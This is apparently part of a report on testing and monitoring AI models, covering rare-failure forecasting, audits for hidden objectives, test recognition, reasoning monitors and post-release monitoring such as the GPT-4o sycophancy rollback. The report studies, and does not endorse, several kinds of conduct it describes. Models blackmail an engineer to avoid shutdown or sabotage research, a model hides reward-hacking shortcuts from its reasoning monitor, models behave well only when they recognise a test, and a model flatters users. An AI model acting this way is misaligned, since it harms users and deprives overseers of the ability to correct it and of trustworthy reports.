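Proverbio and colleagues' mathematical models of a colony contain a threshold, and the simulated colonies showed slowing down, so a missing threshold doesn't explain the failure. But the signs took about 1,600 days to become statistically clear, and a year of data never produced a lasting warning, however frequent the measurements.

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined plant and animal plankton communities in nine lakes. Only four of the 18 communities had crossed the kind of threshold that the theory describes. Most warning signs predicted change no better than chance, even though the researchers chose the data preparation that gave the best results in the lakes that shifted.

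Some lakes did show warning signs before they changed. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review, describes sediment from one lake that flickered between clear and murky conditions for years before it turned murky for good. In an experiment on a Wisconsin lake, researchers increased predation by fish-eating fish, and both variance and correlation rose before the food web shifted. But the researchers knew that a change was coming and pushed the lake towards it slowly.

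Other studies explain why success in one case may not carry over to the next. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, warning signs may appear only very close to the threshold. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that analysts can choose measures and alarm levels that accurately detect past tipping points but give false alarms or miss future ones.

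These problems are likely to be worse for AI. The theory requires conditions to change slowly compared with the system's recovery, but a company can replace the model behind an assistant overnight. If the new model pushes users past a threshold in one step, there may be no period of slow recovery to observe. The method works better for gradual changes, such as a team delegating slightly more work each month, but only if someone measures the team often enough.

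### Estimating rare failures from a small sample

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 typical requests and gets no dangerous answer. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean 3,000 dangerous answers in a million requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same requests by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure:

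1. Collect requests like those that users will send.
2. For each, estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to sample many answers to the same request.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier requests.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, implies that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line.
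5. Extend the line to the riskiest request expected among n requests.

Along this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In the invented example below, it halves each time. The developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the others.

| Number of requests | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance that it causes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
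| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk, which is the worse mistake for safety, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

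The method also worked for choices such as whether a model would try to avoid being shut down. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 when no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in those cases, because ordinary testing has found nothing. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to agents that act freely.

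Measuring a very small probability p by sampling takes a large number of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by steering a copy of the model towards harmful answers, then correcting for how much more likely the steering made them.

The method forecasts the effect of more requests, with everything else unchanged. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the kinds of requests change, as they may when attackers adapt to a model or ordinary users find new uses for it. A developer's estimate of the worst answer could therefore be good for the first million requests but poor for requests made a year later.

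### Asking forecasters

People can take into account things that no curve contains, such as a delayed product or a new law. To get forecasts worth scoring, an evaluator would:

1. Write a question with a date, a number and a source that will settle it.
2. Ask each person for a probability before they see anyone else's.
3. Combine the answers, for example by taking the median.
4. Score them when the answer is known, and give more weight to people with good records.

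A common score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people with excellent forecasting records gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the squared errors of the two forecasts were 0.95 and 0.84. This miss alone doesn't prove bad judgement, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But both groups also underestimated progress on several AI benchmarks, which suggests they shared an assumption that progress would be slower, and averaging in more forecasts based on that assumption wouldn't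 correct it.

Forecasters may also predict a measure correctly but miss what it implies about a system's abilities. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of pretraining loss.

Many public predictions are too vague to score. For example, Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. Because of the word "could", this prediction would not be wrong even if no burst came. A scorable version would be "a 40% chance that the loss on the same code sample falls by more than 0.2 during 2027".

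### Scoring a forecast of a trajectory

Forecasters should predict values for several dates and record them before anyone knows the outcome. In Emergence World, by contrast, researchers identified the first-week differences after the outcome was known. Forecasts should be scored on whether they beat a simple baseline.

In the invented example of two assistants, the unaided success rate of assistant A's users falls from 60% to 54.2% in five weeks. The table compares two simple forecasts made in week five.

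| Week | Actual | No further change | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 46.1% | 54.2% | 45.0% |
| 26 | 35.5% | 54.2% | 30.0% |
| 52 | 21.0% | 54.2% | 0.0% |
| Average error (points) | – | 20.0 | 9.2 |

The skill score is one minus the ratio of the forecast's average error to the average error from assuming no change. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than assuming no change scores 0. The straight line scores 1 − 9.2/20.0 = 0.54. This average hides the difference between an error of about 1 point in week 13 and 21 points in week 52, so evaluators should report the error for each date.

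Forecasters should also give ranges. A suitable score for a range that they believe has an 80% chance of containing the outcome is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. Lower is better. If the outcome is 21%, a range of 15–30% scores 15. A range of 25–30% misses by 4 points and scores 5 + 10 × 4 = 45, so an overly narrow range can score worse than a wide one.

Near a threshold, a single expected value can be useless. If the company in the earlier example is equally likely to end with nobody or everybody checking the AI's work, the expected share of people checking is 50%, but the company will almost certainly not settle there. Forecasters should instead give a probability for each endstate, and these forecasts can be assessed with the Brier score.

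A forecaster's record is reliable only if it covers many systems, because scores for several dates on one system aren't independent tests. If a forecaster misjudges assistant A's decline, for example, the forecasts for weeks 26 and 52 will both be wrong for the same reason.

### Setting a date for the forecast to prove useful

A forecast is useful only if its accuracy can be checked before the decision. Suppose a school must renew or replace assistant A in week 52, and switching takes eight weeks. The school has to decide by week 44, so it must check the forecast's accuracy before then.

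Early data can't distinguish between rival forecasts until they differ by more than the measurement error. Suppose one forecaster expects users' unaided success to fall by 2% of its current value each week, while another expects it to fall in a straight line. In week 13 their forecasts differ by 1.1 points, but a test of 500 users has a standard error of 2.2 points. The difference first exceeds twice the standard error in week 24. With only 50 users, it wouldn't do so until week 40, leaving four weeks to decide.

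The school could therefore test 500 users in week 24 and agree beforehand to drop any forecast that misses the result by more than twice the standard error. If it drops them all, it should base its decision on the decline it has already measured and allow for a wide range of later outcomes.

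## Stress-testing and examining models that behave alike

The school in the last example had to wait until week 24 for the rival forecasts to diverge, but the right test can reveal some differences immediately. Two children may know every product up to 12 × 12, one because she can multiply and the other because he has memorised the table. Asking them for 13 × 17 shows which child can multiply. Similarly, an evaluator can give two models with equal scores an unusual task, or examine the numbers they compute on the way to an answer.

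### A hundred training runs with nearly the same score

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

They then gave every run a second test called HANS, which uses sentence pairs for which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

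| Test | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS pairs that reuse words misleadingly | 5% | 55% |
| Only pairs that swap subject and object | 0.0% | 66.2% |

Guessing would score 50% on HANS, so even the best runs had not mastered these sentences. On the standard test, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of questions on average, so reading their answers one by one would have revealed little. The runs scored fairly consistently on the other five main categories of HANS, so an evaluator who tested only those would have missed most of the difference.

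Juneja and colleagues later found that the runs also fall into two groups internally, according to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023). If two runs both use the shortcut, or both use grammar, one model's internal numbers can be gradually changed into the other's along a path where the model keeps working well. The researchers found no such path between the groups. The grouping almost exactly matches the HANS scores, but an evaluator would still need HANS, or a similar test, to learn which group is better.

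### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem the general name "underspecification". A training process is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. The data and the score don't determine which of these models the developer gets, so it depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed.

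Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this difference, but not β or D separately. The table applies their equations to two invented diseases.

| | Disease 1 | Disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Days infectious (D) | 2 | 20 |
| Transmission rate per day (β) | 0.60 | 0.15 |
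| Early growth rate per day | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Share infected at the peak | 1.5% | 30% |
| Share infected by the end | 31% | 94% |

A doctor could tell these diseases apart within weeks by checking how long patients stay infectious, but not from any amount of early case data.

Underspecification differs from a flaw that every trained model shares. D'Amour and colleagues mention software for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks really do predict cancer in the training data, so any model that scores as well as possible will use them, and retraining it won't help. With underspecification, some of the equally good models are fine, and the developer needs a way to find them. To check for it, D'Amour and colleagues:

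1. train the same model several times, changing only something arbitrary such as the random seed;
2. confirm that the ordinary scores are nearly equal;
3. run stress tests on every version, for example on separate groups of people, on data from a new source, or on pairs of inputs that differ in one detail;
4. check whether the stress-test scores vary a lot, and whether the ordinary score predicts them.

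In one case, researchers built 1,000 versions of a genetic predictor of eye pressure, using data mostly from British people. The versions did about equally well on other British people but varied far more on people from elsewhere. The rank correlation between versions' scores on the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the version with the best British score would have been little better than picking at random for people from elsewhere.

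*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates real differences between training runs from luck with the test questions. It describes training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but this would fall to an estimated 0.21 points with an unlimited set of questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of its variation was real. An evaluator who finds a small gap between two runs should therefore repeat the test with new questions before looking for a cause.

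Current models can be underspecified as well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents about a different description of its intended character. They then gave both models the same alignment training, which teaches a model how its developer wants it to behave. The models adopted different values, so identical final training doesn't guarantee that two models will behave alike.

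### Auditing a model with a planted objective

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model can't tell whether the model has no problems or the audit missed them. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting a problem in a model and asking people who don't know about it to investigate.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether investigators could uncover a model's hidden objective. The researchers taught a model about errors in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also began exploiting errors that this training had not rewarded, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing the scorer. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using a mixture of searches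 through the training data, prompts designed to provoke revealing answers, and examination of the model's internals. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find it.

One team is too few to show that messages alone are never enough, but the result is a reason to doubt anyone with such limited access who reports finding no problems. Newer tools may reduce auditors' need to see the training data. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe a language model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. AI auditors with this tool did better than those without it on a benchmark of deliberately misaligned models, and could succeed without seeing the training data. The training rewards accurate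 reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that a description is true, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods.

Audits with planted objectives measure how often auditors find real problems, but developers also need to know how often auditors raise false alarms. Suppose auditors catch 75% of hidden objectives but also flag 10% of normal models, and 5% of all models have a hidden objective. Out of 1,000 models, they would correctly flag about 38 and wrongly flag 95, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false. Developers should therefore also give auditors some normal models, without telling them which ones are normal.

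A planted objective may also be easier to find than an accidental one, because researchers give the model a single clear aim and the documents they use leave traces. An accidental objective might be a loose collection of habits that no document describes.

### Internal directions that track a model's character

Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot warmer by adding a list of numbers to its internal activity. Evaluators can use the same kind of list to measure a model without changing it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) call these lists persona vectors, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how they work. To build one for flattery, a researcher would:

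1. start from a description of flattery in ordinary language, and use it to generate prompts that bring out flattering replies and prompts that bring out frank ones;
2. record the model's internal activity while it writes both kinds of reply;
3. subtract the average for the frank replies from the average for the flattering ones.

If further training moves the model's typical activity along the resulting direction, the model has probably become more flattering, even if its replies to a short list of test questions look the same as before. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that changes in a model's character after training correlated closely with movement along the matching direction. They could also use the directions to identify training data likely to cause an unwanted change, which gives developers a warning before training starts.

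A direction covers only the trait that someone thought to describe. An evaluator who tracks flattery and dishonesty will miss a growing tendency to discourage users from consulting a doctor. The direction may also pick up something that accompanies the trait, such as an enthusiastic tone. Evaluators can check for this by adding the direction to the model's activations and asking independent raters whether the replies become more flattering or only more enthusiastic.

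### Alignment training that carried over, and training that did not

A stress test is most useful when it is unlike anything the developer trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Anthropic's own models. In the test scenarios, an AI agent has a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then trained copies of it on different data.

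| Training data | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that avoid the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with replies that also explain the ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

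The last two rows look equal, but on a broader automated audit the model trained on advice misbehaved least. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on scenarios like the test can remove the misbehaviour it measures without much reducing misbehaviour elsewhere, which makes the remaining problem harder to detect. This also happened in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on such scenarios, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the 4.6 models, which were not trained this way.

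Other kinds of training carried over to new situations too. Training one model on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, along with stories about AIs that behave well, cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

A stress test can also make only a small change. When Kutasov and colleagues changed only the AI's name in a sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often under other names than as Claude. They suspect that its safety training had attached good behaviour to the character called Claude, and that under other names the model reverted to behaviour learned from science fiction.

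*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

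These findings are compatible because the tests differ in how far they are from the training. A second benchmark for deception still tests deception, whereas a model that learned to be candid in conversation has to generalize much further to be candid when it writes code. Kutasov and colleagues also chose their methods by trying many, mostly on older and smaller models, and keeping those that worked, so a developer can't use their successes to estimate how often a new method will carry over.

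Bad habits can also generalise. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained a model to take shortcuts that did only minor harm, and its rate of successful shortcuts on tasks where they would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks had a similar structure, so this too was fairly narrow generalisation. Still, an evaluator who finds a model cheating on a trivial task has good reason to test it on important ones.

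### A measure that improved for the wrong reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators read it for signs of trouble. In a small Google training run that wasn't part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts (passing a task's checks without doing what the task asked) was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well as to the model's solutions. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving.

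In fact, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. To combine these figures, suppose that the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start, and that the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
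| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this assumption, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, while those the model mentioned fell by only a tenth. The vocabulary fell much more, perhaps because the model discussed each shortcut more briefly or in blander words.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, Google found that talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

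This is the same failure as training a chatbot on its first-week ratings, but it is worse for an overseer because it damages the measure meant to reveal hidden problems. Internal directions could fail the same way if a developer trained a model to keep its flattery score low, because the model might learn to flatter people through some internal route that the direction doesn't cover.

Counting shortcuts from a model's actions is safer than relying on the model's own account or another AI's judgement. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one. This method will miss any shortcut that nobody planted, so evaluators still need to inspect some solutions by hand.

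### When a model recognises the test

Models can often recognise a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the vending machine simulation, and this greatly weakens the evidence from a good result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real situations of some kind. If it can't recognise tests, it has about a 1% chance of getting through 20 of them without misbehaving, so a clean record would be strong evidence of safety. If it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 2% of tests and has a 67% chance of a clean record over the same 20 tests.

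Running more of the same tests helps only slowly, and not at all if the model recognises every one as a test. For example, Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so. How reassuring that result is depends partly on how many of those tests the model recognised.

Evaluators can't reliably tell whether a model thinks it is being tested by searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues helped audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, their tool found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it thought it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. Lindsey expects written reasoning to become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has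 reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Evaluators may also be able to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, uses as its main example Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, which involved changing the model's internal activity so that it was less inclined to treat a scenario as a test. If a model misbehaves more often with this steering, recognition was probably improving its score. However, changing a model's internal activity can disrupt other things, so evaluators should also try random changes of the same strength. If those increase misbehaviour just as much, the cause is the disruption.

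The easiest safeguard is to build tests from real tasks. With users' permission, a developer could replay records of ordinary work up to the point where a shortcut becomes available. The model would then have few clues that anything is unusual, though it could still notice if a tool returned implausible results.

### Why a present difference does not determine the endstate

All these methods compare models as they are now. McCoy and colleagues' stress test identifies the runs that misread swapped sentences, but it doesn't measure how often users will write such sentences or whether users will notice the mistakes. A tutoring model with a strong internal tendency to give away answers may do a great deal of damage in one school but little in another where students take weekly tests without it. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to run a trial or model the setting where the AI will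 be used.

Models also change as developers keep training them, and agents may behave differently once they work among other agents. Suppose one model takes shortcuts in 4% of tasks and another in 8%. If each round of training multiplies the first rate by 1.5 and the second by 0.9, the rates after three rounds will be 13.5% and 5.8%, so the model that looked safer will be taking shortcuts more than twice as often as the other.

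To anticipate such a reversal, a developer needs to know what the training rewards as well as what the model does today. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to measure which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. This could help predict the results of the next round of training if the tasks and rewards stay similar. It can't predict what happens after a developer changes them, or how a year of use will affect users.

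## Monitoring after release and deciding when to stop

Some differences between models appear only in ordinary use. To act on them, a developer has to notice them and be able to return to an earlier version. OpenAI did both within days when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, went wrong in April 2025. But it had already tested the update on real users and had decided to release it based on the results.

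### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

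Before the release, automated tests of the model's ability and behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small randomised trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, which none of the tests required for release measured. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

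The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

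A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have prevented this. The trial judged the update by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, so the good ratings were weak evidence. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

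It is harder to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved. Testers may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, but nobody writes about those cases afterwards. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, too few to estimate how often such impressions are right. A company could record each tester's verdict before anyone sees the trial results, then check it against what happens later.

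OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and promised to announce even small updates. These changes should help catch another flattering model. But flattery is visible in single replies, and OpenAI saw it after only two days of monitoring. A slow loss of skill would not be visible in single replies or within two days.

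### A procedure for releasing a new version

1. Name the late outcomes that matter and the groups most at risk, and measure those outcomes in a sample of people before they get the new version.
2. Run stress tests and simulations, then write down a forecast for each date on which you will test users.
3. Write down which results would stop the release, who will decide and what they will do.
4. Release in stages, choosing at random who gets the new version first.
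5. Keep a holdout on the earlier version after everyone else has moved.
6. On the chosen dates, test random samples from both groups without the AI.
7. Investigate whenever two measures disagree.
8. Keep the earlier version ready to run, and practise switching back to it.

The third step needs numerical thresholds. In the invented example of assistants A and B, suppose B is the current version and A is meant to replace it. The developer could decide to withdraw A if its users' unaided success is at least 5 points below the holdout's and the gap is at least 2.5 times its standard error.

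The usual multiple is 2, but the developer plans four tests, in weeks 5, 13, 26 and 52, and each could raise a false alarm. With new samples each time and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 19% chance that at least one test would show a spurious gap, in either direction, between two equally good versions. A multiple of 2.5 reduces this to about 5%. With 1,200 people per group, a developer following this rule would have about an 87% chance of withdrawing A in week 5.

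Disagreement between measures is often the first sign of a problem. If ratings rise while unaided scores fall, the new version may be doing more of the work for people. It may also have attracted weaker users who are grateful for the help. The developer can check for this by comparing only people who were randomly assigned before the release. Either explanation is worth a few days of investigation before the next stage.

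The rule should also cover missing results. Once a product is selling well, the company has little reason to finish a slow test, as with confirmatory drug trials. It could commit in advance to shrinking the release back to the previous stage if the week-26 results haven't arrived by week 30.

None of this works once people can download a model, but the developer can first offer it on its own servers for some months.

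### What each method costs and detects

The costs below are rough and assume a company that already has many users.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Divergence it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests and examination of a model's internals | Low | Hours to weeks | Models that already differ but score the same on ordinary tests |
| Long-running agent simulations | Moderate | Days to weeks | Compounding errors; effects of agents on each other |
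| Mathematical models of feedback | Low, but good parameter estimates are expensive | Weeks | Feedback and thresholds, if the equations are right |
| Surrogate index | Low if records of past cases exist | Weeks | Slow changes that pass through the early measures |
| Automated review of conversations | Low per conversation | Days after release | Changes in behaviour that show in the text |
| Holdout with repeated unaided tests | High | Months to years | Slow changes in users, whatever their cause |
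| Randomised schools or towns | Very high | Months to years | Effects that spread between people |

A developer who can use only one of the slow methods should usually choose a holdout with unaided tests, because it can detect harm without a theory of how the harm arises. It would still miss any harm that affects both groups.

### How many users it takes to rule out a rare harm

A staged release limits how many people a bad version can hurt, but the early stages may be too small to reveal a rare harm. Suppose n people use a new version and none suffers the harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level, which is very close to 3/n when the rate is small.

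| Users without a case | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A trial of 3,000 people may find no harm even if the true rate is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the harm would affect 500,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025. At 1 in 10,000, it would affect 50,000.

The calculation assumes that the developer notices every case. If it notices only one in ten, 30,000 users without a known case give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, the same as 3,000 users with perfect detection. Detection could realistically be this low, since doctors and patients report only a small share of drug side effects. The users must also resemble later users, and the developer must follow them for long enough.

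Harms that also happen without the AI are much harder to rule out. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 people have a mental health crisis in a given month anyway, and a new chatbot raises this to 11. The extra harm is 1 in 10,000, as before, but crises will occur among both users and non-users, so the developer has to compare the two rates. The developer needs about 840,000 people in each group for an even chance of detecting the difference.

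### The cost of holding back a better system

Caution also does harm if the new version is better. Suppose a million people use an AI for medical questions, and a new version either prevents or causes one serious error a week for every 10,000 people who use it. The developer will find out which from a 26-week test. The table shows the effect of giving the new version to different shares of users during the test.

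| Share of users with the new version | Errors it could have prevented but didn't, if it is better | Extra errors it causes, if it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,340 | 260 |
| 50% | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| 99% | 26 | 2,574 |

If the two possibilities are equally likely, all three choices lead to 1,300 expected errors. If the new version has a 90% chance of being better, releasing it to only 10% of users leads to 2,132 expected errors, compared with 281 for releasing it to 99%. A small holdout therefore keeps expected errors low while allowing continued measurement of a version that is probably good.

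The answer changes if reversing the harm is harder than postponing the benefit. If an error the new version causes counts five times as much as one it fails to prevent, the developer should release it slowly whenever the chance that it is worse exceeds one in six. Stress tests and simulations can help estimate that chance before release.

A company that replaces its models every few months can't wait for a year of results before each release. It can release after shorter tests, keep the holdout running, and use the later results to decide how to train the next version. The earlier version may also have harmful late effects that nobody has measured.

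### Looking for lost autonomy in real conversations

A company can search its existing user conversations for signs of harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers defined a conversation as disempowering if it leads users to form false beliefs about the world, make value judgements that aren't truly theirs, or act against their own values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly rated whether a conversation had the potential to do these things.

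One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated each remaining conversation's potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common, occurring in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The severe forms of the other two each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In typical severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a coordinated plot, declared a romantic partner abusive, or wrote messages to a partner that the user appeared to send unchanged.

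The rates varied widely by subject. At least moderate potential for one of these harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software. Because software accounted for roughly 40% of all use, an average over all conversations understates the risk in subjects like relationships and health.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Most of them still held the belief. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that didn't reflect their values, often sending a message the AI wrote and then regretting it.

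Anthropic would not have learned of this from user ratings. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than the average conversation, and OpenAI had added the same kind of rating to GPT-4o's training. Anthropic's feedback records also showed such conversations becoming more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. Two new Claude models came out around that time, but the people who chose to give feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

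Sharma and colleagues think their estimates of actual harm are probably too low, because people may regret a decision without returning to tell the chatbot. But errors in the automated ratings could also make some figures too high. More than 95% of ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. The reported rate of severe cases for false beliefs works out to about 1,140 conversations. If the software wrongly gave that rating to one conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those would be false alarms.

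The study also had no comparison group. Some people who believe in a plot would have believed in it without Claude, and a transcript can't show what they would have done. The study didn't measure declining skill either, which the researchers count as disempowering only if people need the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values.

Combining this method with a staged release would solve part of the problem. If a developer gives a new version to a random half of users and reviews both halves' conversations from the same week, changes in who gives feedback or in public trust should affect both halves equally. The developer would need about 290,000 conversations from each half to detect a 20% increase in the severe rate for false beliefs, or more if many come from the same people. That is feasible for a large chatbot. The comparison would show whether the new version produces more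 worrying conversations, but the developer would still need to contact users later to learn whether their lives had changed.

### Who can check from outside

The company usually holds the conversation data, assigns users to groups and decides what to publish. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR access to its offices and internal tools, an arrangement that *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as employee-like. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, though it made no redactions (Jurkovic,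 Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

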